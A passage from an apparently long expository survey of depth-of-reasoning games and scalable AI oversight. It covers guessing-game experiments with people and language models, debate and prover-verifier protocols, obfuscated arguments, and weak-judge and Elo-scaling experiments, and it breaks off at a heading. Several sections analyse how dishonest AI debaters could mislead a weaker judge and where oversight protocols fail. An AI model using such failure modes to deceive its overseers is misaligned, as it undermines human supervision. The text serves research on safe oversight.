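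*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models in one formula. A level-k player gives opponents at each lower level h a weight of p^(k−h) times their true share, where p is a number between 0 and 1. Setting p to 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy model. As p approaches 0, almost all the weight falls on level k−1, as in the level-k model. With p at 1/2 and τ at 1.5, the level-2 guess is 25.

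### How thinking further can lose

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13. Among the 67 people who played the two-thirds version, the average first guess was 36.7, so the best guess was about 24.5, and nobody chose 0. In this version and one that used half the average, almost 50 per cent of guesses were close to level 1 or 2, and at most 10 per cent were at level 3 or higher.

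A level-2 player, who guesses 22.2, misses 24.5 by 2.3. A level-3 player misses by 9.7, more than a level-1 player's 8.8. Someone who reasons all the way to 0 misses by 24.5, about as much as someone who picks 49 without thinking.

A player who guesses 0 in this game loses because their forecast of the other players' guesses is wrong, whereas the agent that loses money by working out the forecast in Newcomb's problem has a correct one. Anyone who can reason as far as 0 can also work out the level 2 guess, and would do well by stopping there. The loss therefore comes from assuming that everyone else can reason as far, rather than from the ability itself.

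Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Guesses fell quickly. In one session, the median went from 33 to 29, 14 and then 10. But the most common depth stayed at two when steps were counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Nagel found more support for a simple learning rule, in which players who aimed too high in one round aim lower in the next, and those who aimed too low aim higher. About 73 per cent of the changes fitted this rule. Play can therefore approach the equilibrium without anyone reasoning more deeply.

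Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of data from guessing games. The estimated number of steps had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, with large differences between groups:

| Group | Players | Average guess | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
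| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

In a version of the game whose equilibrium is 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person roughly doubled the estimated depth of reasoning. People may think further when more money is at stake. Camerer and colleagues also note that, when the equilibrium was 0, players did better with their own guesses than they would have by choosing 0.

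Each group played among its own members, so the game theorists may have guessed lower than the chief executives only because they expected other game theorists to guess low. The table therefore doesn't show that game theorists can reason further than chief executives.

### Separating ability from beliefs about opponents

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied the opponents that New York University undergraduates faced. 91 undergraduates played each other in groups of eight, 99 each faced seven economics graduate students trained in such games, and 85 each faced seven computers that the undergraduates knew chose at random. Undergraduates who faced graduate students behaved more like high-level players than those who played each other did, and those who faced computers behaved more like low-level players.

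In another test, 54 students at the University of British Columbia each made eight guesses against groups that ranged from seven computers to seven graduate students. A little over half seemed to choose at random. The rest guessed lower as graduate students replaced computers, so these students appeared to reason at different levels depending on whom they faced.

Playing against the random computers also tests ability, because everyone knows what to expect from them. Anyone who can take one step of reasoning should guess about 32, allowing for the effect of their own number on the average. About half the students seemed able to take at least one step, but this test doesn't measure how many more they could have taken.

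In the two-player version, players don't need to predict their opponent, because choosing 0 always wins or ties. If the players choose x and y, two-thirds of their average is (x + y)/3, which is always closer to the lower number. When Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel ran this version, only 10 per cent of undergraduates and 37 per cent of people at conferences on economic and psychological decision-making chose 0, as Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) recount in *Strategizing with AI*. Expecting a weak opponent can't explain why the rest chose higher numbers.

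*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) presents a theory that separates a player's ability from their beliefs about the opponent. Players act as if they weigh the mental effort of another step of reasoning, which depends on their ability, against its benefit, which depends on the payoffs. This determines how far they think, and they then choose a move based on how far they expect the opponent to think. A strong reasoner who expects a weak opponent may therefore play like a weak reasoner. In experiments Alaoui and Penta published in 2016, changing people's beliefs about their opponents changed the levels at which they appeared to reason.

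Ability may also affect how well people adjust to their opponents. In 2016, David Gill and Victoria Prowse compared how players with different scores on a cognitive ability test played a repeated guessing game. According to Alekseenko and colleagues, high scorers approached the equilibrium faster and responded better to their opponents' ability. Dietmar Fehr and Steffen Huck found that players below a certain level of ability didn't adjust to their opponents at all. These results suggest that when players are mismatched, the stronger one can adjust to the weaker, who may fail to adjust in return.

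A more recent study by Gill and colleagues separates cognitive ability from good judgement. People with high cognitive ability guessed closer to 0. People with good judgement also guessed lower on average than people with poor judgement, but were less inclined to choose 0 itself.

### Language models in the guessing game

Alekseenko and colleagues put five language models from 2024 and 2025 into 16 settings taken from experiments on people, and collected 50 answers from each model in each setting. The prompt described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and education as they did. The table compares the models' average guesses with the best guess against the real participants, which is two-thirds of their average:

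| | Against Nagel's participants (best guess 24.5) | Against game theory conference audiences (best guess 12.7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Llama's guesses were the closest to the equilibrium and the furthest from the best guess in both cases. The GPT models did well against Nagel's participants but hardly changed their guesses against the game theorists, where Claude did best.

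All five models guessed lower when the prompt described opponents with high rather than low scores on a cognitive reflection test. In the two-thirds game, Gemini averaged 0.4 against high scorers and 24.9 against low scorers. In the two-player game, Llama averaged only 0.9 against a conference audience, but Alekseenko and colleagues report that no model identified 0 as the dominant choice. A low guess is therefore weak evidence that a model understands why guessing low is right.

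The results also depend on wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's participants rose from 22.2 to 33.5, or from level 2 to level 1.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) told 28 models that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves, with 50 trials of each. Twenty-one models guessed significantly lower against AI than against humans, typically 0 against AI and 20 against humans. Twelve of the 21 immediately guessed 0 against AI opponents. Older or smaller models mostly did not adjust their guesses to their opponents. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, typically guessed 50 against everyone.

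Kim interprets these adjustments as self-awareness, because many models lowered their guesses slightly further when told that the opponents were like them. But that further difference averaged only about one point, and the larger adjustment requires only the assumption that AI systems are more rational than people. The models may also have overrated other AI systems. If all 28 had played each other with their typical guesses against AI, the best guess would have been around 5 or 6, not 0. Human players also seem to expect language models to be rational, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025).

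Some language models reason less deeply than people do in experiments. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found only levels 0 to 1 in its agents. Model size explains some of the variation. In the setting with Nagel's participants, Alekseenko and colleagues found that the average guess fell from 53 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 17.7 for one with 405 billion.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also found that level depended on size among the older Qwen 2.5 models, and that it stayed fixed during play. In a ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared fund, people start by giving about half their money and gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed steady or rose, whatever the model's size. The models also kept contributing in the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect.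 Teo concludes that they retrieve a level associated with the type of game instead of working one out from the particular game.

### Inferring how far an opponent thinks

The guessing game is a poor test of whether a model works out its answer, because the model's training data probably included discussions of the game. Many other games can't show how deeply a player reasons, because players at different levels make the same move. In a simple bargaining game, for example, a level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player leaves. A level-2 player claims whatever a level-1 player leaves, which is the same amount the level-0 player claimed.

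In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed four games that avoid this problem up to a depth of 9 or 10. In one, each of two players requests an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the opponent also gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

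Zhang and Sarkar tested four models against opponents that reasoned at levels 0 to 9. When the prompt described how far the opponent reasoned, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B made exactly the right move in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 per cent, and its wrong moves were usually just one level short. In those cases it worked out the best reply at each step correctly but took the wrong number of steps.

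In another condition, the models saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. With the least variation, the models were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in the request game, 55 to 66 per cent in a version with five players in a ring, 10 to 18 per cent in an auction, and less than 3 per cent in a bargaining game. They often reasoned several steps too far against an opponent that did no strategic reasoning, even when they had correctly identified how it would play.

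Models were more accurate when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 40 per cent in those trials and 19 per cent in the rest, though only 6 per cent of its trials contained such reasoning. This is a correlation, and easier trials may have prompted more of this reasoning.

These models could therefore often follow a chain of best replies for ten steps, far more than people usually do, but they were much less reliable at working out how many steps to take. The opponents also always reasoned one step less deeply than the correct reply required, because the right reply to a level-9 opponent, for example, is a level-10 move. None of these experiments had a weaker model predict a stronger model's answers question by question.

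But a stronger opponent isn't always harder to predict. Twelve of Kim's models typically guessed 0 against other AI systems, which anyone who knows the equilibrium could have predicted without simulating them. In an experiment by Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues, described by Alekseenko and colleagues, 72 per cent of participants felt better able to predict a game theorist than a granny. Predicting that a strong reasoner will give the ideal answer works only if the predictor already knows that answer. An overseer who consults a stronger system because nobody knows the answer can't do this, although grading an answer after seeing it may be easier than predicting it.

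### Language models that read each other's code

Language models can also play the source-code games that FairBot was designed for. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the first such experiments. Lin and colleagues give a language model the opponent's program and ask it to write a program that responds well. They run the result, tell the model the payoff and any coding errors, and ask for a revision. The other player's program then adapts in the same way. This method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents moving around a grid must cooperate to collect food.

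FairBot looks for a proof, whereas a language model reads the code and estimates what the program will do. The model can therefore misread a program, and an opponent might write one that is easy to misread. Lin and colleagues used tasks that reward coordination, which give an opponent little reason to try this. The tasks also don't measure what happens when one player's model is much better at reading code than the other's.

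Lin and colleagues chose to work with programs because a neural network consists of millions of numbers, and another agent can't easily work out from them how the network will behave. A player who reads a program knows what will run in the game, but not how the language model that wrote it would act outside the game.

### Depth of reasoning and axiom strength

Each level in these experiments refers to the one below, as in the tower PA+n. Moving up the tower only adds theorems, but a level-3 player in the guessing game makes a different guess from a level-2 player, often a worse one. A level-k player's belief that everyone else is at level k−1 may also be false, unlike the axioms added in the tower.

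Stronger axioms wouldn't help anyone reach a higher level in the guessing game. Each step multiplies the previous guess by two-thirds, so anyone with a pocket calculator can find that the guess at level 100 is about 10^(−16). PA can prove what the guess is at every level, and a player who reasons in ZFC would get the same numbers. People stop after one or two steps because they lose track, don't think it's worth the effort, or expect others to stop. Axioms matter when a move depends on a fact that one side can't prove, as with WaitFairBot, and the guessing game contains no such fact.

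Depth of reasoning is closer to computing power, but the theorems on automata don't apply to it either. A machine may need exponentially more memory to exploit a smaller one that has prepared a secret sequence. In the guessing game, one extra step of reasoning is enough to beat a group of level-1 players, though it is hard to know that they are at level 1.

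## Theorems on weak verifiers and strong provers

A weak party that can't predict a stronger one may still be able to judge its claims. Unlike a predictor, a judge sees the stronger party's answer before making a decision, can demand evidence for it, and can reject it if the stronger party doesn't provide that evidence. Computer scientists call the strong party the prover and the weak party the verifier. Since the 1980s they have studied how much a verifier can safely accept from a prover it doesn't trust, and some AI researchers hope to supervise AI systems in the same way.

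### P, NP and PSPACE

The theorems classify yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. By convention, a computation is fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length.

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a number is prime.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid shows that a large sudoku has a solution.
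- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

P lies within NP, and NP lies within PSPACE because a computer can try every piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ. If P and PSPACE were equal, a fast judge could answer all these questions alone, and the theorems about provers would still be true but much less useful.

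### Interactive proofs

A fast verifier that only reads written evidence can check claims in NP. It can check many more if it can also ask questions and toss coins. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The verifier should accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, reject false ones with high probability. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a fast verifier with random coins can check any claim in PSPACE this way, a result written as IP = PSPACE.

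The main technique lets the verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose both parties know a polynomial g in ten variables, with no variable raised to a power above 3. Setting each variable to 0 or 1 gives 1,024 values, and the prover claims that they add up to S. Both parties do all arithmetic modulo a prime of about a billion.

1. The prover sends a formula s(x), again with no power above 3. It is supposed to give the total when the first variable is x and the other nine take all their values.
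2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = S.
3. The verifier picks a random number r. The prover must now defend s(r) as the total when the first variable is r, which is a sum of only 512 values.
4. They repeat this for the other variables. After ten rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier works out g once.

If S is wrong, any formula that passes step 2 must differ from the correct one. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most three values of x, so the chance that the random number hides the error is at most about 3 in a billion. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false total, and the verifier catches the last one by computing g. Over ten rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most about 30 in a billion. Shamir showed how to turn any PSPACE claim into a longer series of checks like these.

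Step 4 requires the verifier to work out g for numbers such as 417,332,906, not just for 0 and 1. That is impossible if part of the computation is a human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, because nobody has a formula for it. Theorists therefore treat the judgement as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general for computations that consult a black box.

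### Debate

A verifier that has no formula to check can use a second strong party instead. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

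Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. The true total is $51,200, but Alice claims $51,300. The judge has time to look up one invoice.

1. Alice states a total for the first 512 invoices and another for the last 512. If the two don't add up to $51,300, Alice loses at once.
2. The true totals of the halves add up to $51,200, so at least one of Alice's figures is wrong. Bob names that half.
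3. Alice splits it into two groups of 256, Bob names a group with a wrong total, and so on.
4. Ten halvings leave a single invoice. Alice has had to claim, say, that it is for $150. The judge looks it up, finds that it is for $50, and declares Bob the winner.

The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice. If Alice's original total had been correct, she could have given correct figures throughout, and Bob could only have led the judge to a correct invoice. A million invoices would take twenty halvings. But the method depends on Bob's knowledge. If the whole error is in one invoice and the judge instead chooses the halves at random, the probability of reaching it is 1 in 1,024.

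Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. A judge alone can answer questions in P, and one who checks a single system's evidence can answer questions in NP. Debates with a larger fixed number of statements cover classes that contain NP, and debates whose length can grow polynomially with the length of the question cover all of PSPACE. The judge sees only the one line of argument that the debaters choose.

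However, the best play may require far too much computation. To settle a debate over how many primes lie below 2^300, a judge needs 300 halvings of the range and one test of whether a number is prime. But an honest debater must know the exact count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^150 steps, which no computer could carry out.

### Debates that an honest side can afford

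Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this cost in 2023 with doubly efficient debate. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most a constant multiple of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, describes a simple version in which Alice writes out every step of the task, including a prediction of each human judgement it calls for. Bob then names one step that he claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement however long the task is.

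The judge doesn't need to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. More generally, if a debate of polynomial length can settle a question of n bits, some debate can settle it with a judge who reads only a constant multiple of log n bits. This general result again allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

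Human judges don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary at random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that 75 per cent of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. This works only if small errors have a limited effect, meaning that when every such probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ, for some fixed K.

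The number of ratings is then proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task. But it can still be impractical. With the constants in the published protocol, one objection takes about 20 million ratings when K is 1. (The version that the paper's authors checked in Lean uses different constants.)

Doubly efficient debate also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An AI system may reach its conclusion in far fewer steps. If it takes a million steps and each needs a million more to explain, the full argument has a trillion steps. Alice would need about two million if she listed the original million and explained only the one that Bob disputes, but Bob would then have to know which step to dispute.

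### Flaws that neither side can find

Someone may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time.

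Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into two halves and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which. After about 1,000 halvings, one candidate is left. If Bob has guessed each time, the probability that this candidate is a factor is less than 1 in 10^300. With the invoices, Bob could find the false total by adding up each half, but here neither debater can work out which half contains a factor.

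A judge can't solve this by shifting the burden of proof. If Bob loses whenever he can't name the flaw, Alice wins with a false argument. If Bob can win by saying there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by their trials with human debaters, who could build similar arguments about physics problems. In these arguments, a debater supports an answer with claims that are each probably true if the answer is right, but have about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong. A debater who defends a wrong answer with ten such claims can expect about five to be false, but doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano found no way to distinguish these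 arguments from honest ones.

They concluded that honest debaters with limited computing power can establish only what one could verify with about that much computing power. With polynomial-time debaters, the judge can decide only problems in the complexity class MA, a version of NP in which the checker can toss coins. They would trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

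*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob challenge Alice to solve similar problems in which he has secretly planted a solution. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask Alice which half of the range contains a factor of the product. Alice would do no better than chance, which would show that her statements about RSA-2048 were guesses too. The post reports that this works for some kinds of problem but not others.

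### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Bob only estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that the estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true.
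3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They then split that subclaim in the same way.
4. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, Alice gains in proportion to its size, and otherwise loses. Alice can also earn smaller amounts in earlier rounds for showing that Bob's estimates are inconsistent.

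In the factoring example, Bob says that RSA-2048 is certainly not prime and that its smaller factor is equally likely to be in either half of the candidates. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so can't exploit this estimate. When one candidate is left, Bob gives it a probability of less than 1 in 10^300 of being a factor, and the judge almost certainly finds that it isn't one. Alice gains almost nothing because Bob's estimate was so close to correct.

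An honest Alice can win only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50.

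The main theorem concerns arguments with d levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument, honest play earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, including obfuscation, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This upper bound doesn't require stability.

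An obfuscated argument therefore no longer benefits the debater who makes it, but some correct arguments also lose. In a mathematical proof whose thousand steps must all be right, ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs, which a judge can trust if they accept the axioms. They suggest keeping debate for conclusions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

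The theorem's guarantee for Bob is also less practical than it sounds. It holds on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers. The paper describes Bob's computing effort as comparable to Alice's, but this treats the number of subclaims at each level as a small constant. With ten subclaims per level, five levels and a ρ of 4, the theorem's upper bound on Bob's effort is more than 10^17 calls to Alice's strategy, ignoring constant factors, though Bob may need far fewer.

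The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as co-authors.

### Spot-checking instead of finding the flaw

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits each claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If a calculation confirms this, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

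Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 studies support a conclusion, when most of the 99 don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a more than 25 per cent chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he doesn't know which ones are false. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting studies, one false subclaim could mean that most studies didn't support the conclusion, and Bob would object that her argument was too sensitive. Alice would lose this objection even if exactly 50 studies did support the conclusion.

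With five levels and a ρ of 4, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer. About 4,700 runs raise this chance to 99 per cent. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take more than nine billion judgements.

The new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and neither side's honest strategy depends on what the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that this protocol is close to the best possible. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and its final questions all differ, any protocol that treats the judge as a black box needs at least about ρ^d judgements. To reduce this number, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works.

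Since Bob now only calculates and picks at random, a judge with a computer could do much of Bob's job. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) makes the related point that a debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a single-prover argument with the same guarantees. Chen and colleagues give single-prover protocols for robust computations, meaning those whose result stays the same if at most a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong.

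In one of their protocols, the prover fixes its complete list of judgements with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it can't change them later, and proves that the conclusion follows from the list. The verifier then checks 2/ε judgements at random, which is 200 if ε is 1 per cent. A list with more than 1 per cent of its judgements wrong has less than a 14 per cent chance of passing all 200 checks, and 600 checks reduce this to under 0.3 per cent.

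Chen and colleagues also revisit the difficulty with Shamir's method. If the black box can be written as a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier can query it at any number, one query is enough. These conditions might hold for a database, but there is no obvious way to ask a person a question in which a yes or no has been replaced by some other number.

### What the guarantees depend on

All these results need a precise question, with the parties agreeing in advance on how the answers to the subclaims determine the answer to the main claim. In ordinary language, a debater can make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. Barnes and Christiano countered this by saving a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent can ask the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued, what the statement meant. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows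 how to describe precisely as a computation.

The honest debater must also have enough computing power to play honestly, and this requirement determines how much inequality between the debaters is safe. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. The 2023 protocol does not require equal ability, since an honest debater who can carry out the whole task beats an opponent of any strength. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's guarantee allows him more computing power than Alice has, so it does not cover a Bob who is much weaker than Alice. None of the debate protocols protects the judge if both debaters prefer to lie.

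The judge must be right about the small steps. A judge who misreads 1 per cent of invoices would misread about ten of the 1,024. Knowing which ones would let Alice win by putting the whole $100 error on one of them. High average accuracy is not enough when the debaters choose what the judge looks at. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final step to favour the honest side. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. The 2023 paper lists among its open problems whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong about some questions.

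Arguments that can survive a few errors reduce this danger, but they don't help when the judge makes the same mistake throughout. In these theorems, the correct answer is the one the judge would reach if they could make all the small judgements and combine them, so a perfect debate will reproduce any consistent bias the judge has.

The guarantees also cover only the answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who play honestly and follow the rules may still reveal information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

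An overseer that only screens a model's inputs or outputs loses the advantage of demanding evidence. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters weaker than the model they screen can't, in general, catch everything harmful.

Finally, the theorems describe the best strategies, but developers would still have to train AI systems to find them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that for debate to reward the right behaviour, it also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Even with these, the safety case relies on continued training while the system is in use, and claims that this is sufficient only where the stakes are low.

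## Experiments with weak judges of stronger models

The theorems on debate show how a judge could supervise stronger systems if judges and debaters behave as required, but not whether real ones do. Researchers need to know the right answers to score a judge, so they use questions that someone can already answer and create the capability gap themselves. Some let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. Others use a smaller or older model as the judge, or compare models by a general skill rating. The choice matters because a well-chosen quotation can make up for a missing text but not for an inability to follow the reasoning.

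### Hidden texts and smaller judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a strong language model argue for different answers to a reading question. The debaters quoted from a long story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models judging the debates chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent when they saw only the question. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

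Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias* that stronger consultants made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often. A second debater prevents this by giving the judge a reason to doubt the first.

When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, they may help mainly by finding the right passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge sees everything but is a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy, in which a single model tries to persuade the judge, when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. But without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

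Evidence from people was also mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't make people significantly more accurate on the same kind of reading question. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol had seemed to help. They suggest that people may have done well by answering questions they already knew the answers to. If so, the benefit will shrink as models come to know more than their overseers.

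### Learning from a weaker model's labels

An overseer can also train a stronger model instead of judging it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong model can outperform the weak one if it already has the ability and the labels only show it which task to do. With a training method that encouraged it to keep its confident answers, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

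Researchers score such experiments by the share of the performance gap recovered. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 70 per cent with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

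This is less encouraging for oversight than it looks, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their scores. The correct labels therefore guided their search, even though the agents couldn't see them. A person supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer has no such scores. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another of their methods failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the base model, and they had not tried richer ways of questioning it.

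### A capability gap in Elo points

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between overseer and opponent with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H−G)/400)). An overseer wins 24 per cent of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800.

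Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and two ratings for each oversight game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues expect a game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play properly, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once better play is impossible. Programs that models wrote for a simple counting game followed this pattern. For the more complex games, the fits often needed only part of the curve.

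In the debate game, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds. On a test of common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer posing as one of them. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a general gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and 13.5 per cent in Mafia. A judge guessing at random would be right in half of all debates, so the debate result is only slightly better than chance.

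Those estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 1,000 general points above the first overseer, each general point is worth one game point on both sides, and an overseer leads an opponent of equal general ability by 700 game points.

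- In one step, the overseer is 300 points behind and succeeds 15 per cent of the time.
- In two steps, each overseer faces an opponent 500 general points stronger and still leads by 200. It wins 76 per cent of the time, so both steps succeed 58 per cent of the time.
- Six steps raise this to 76 per cent, about the best possible.

If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 0.3 per cent of the time and six steps succeed 0.05 per cent of the time. Extra steps therefore help only when the game favours the overseer. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a system that loses one oversight game will be a trustworthy overseer in the next, although losing a game of Mafia does not make a system trustworthy.

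### When a critic helps a weak judge

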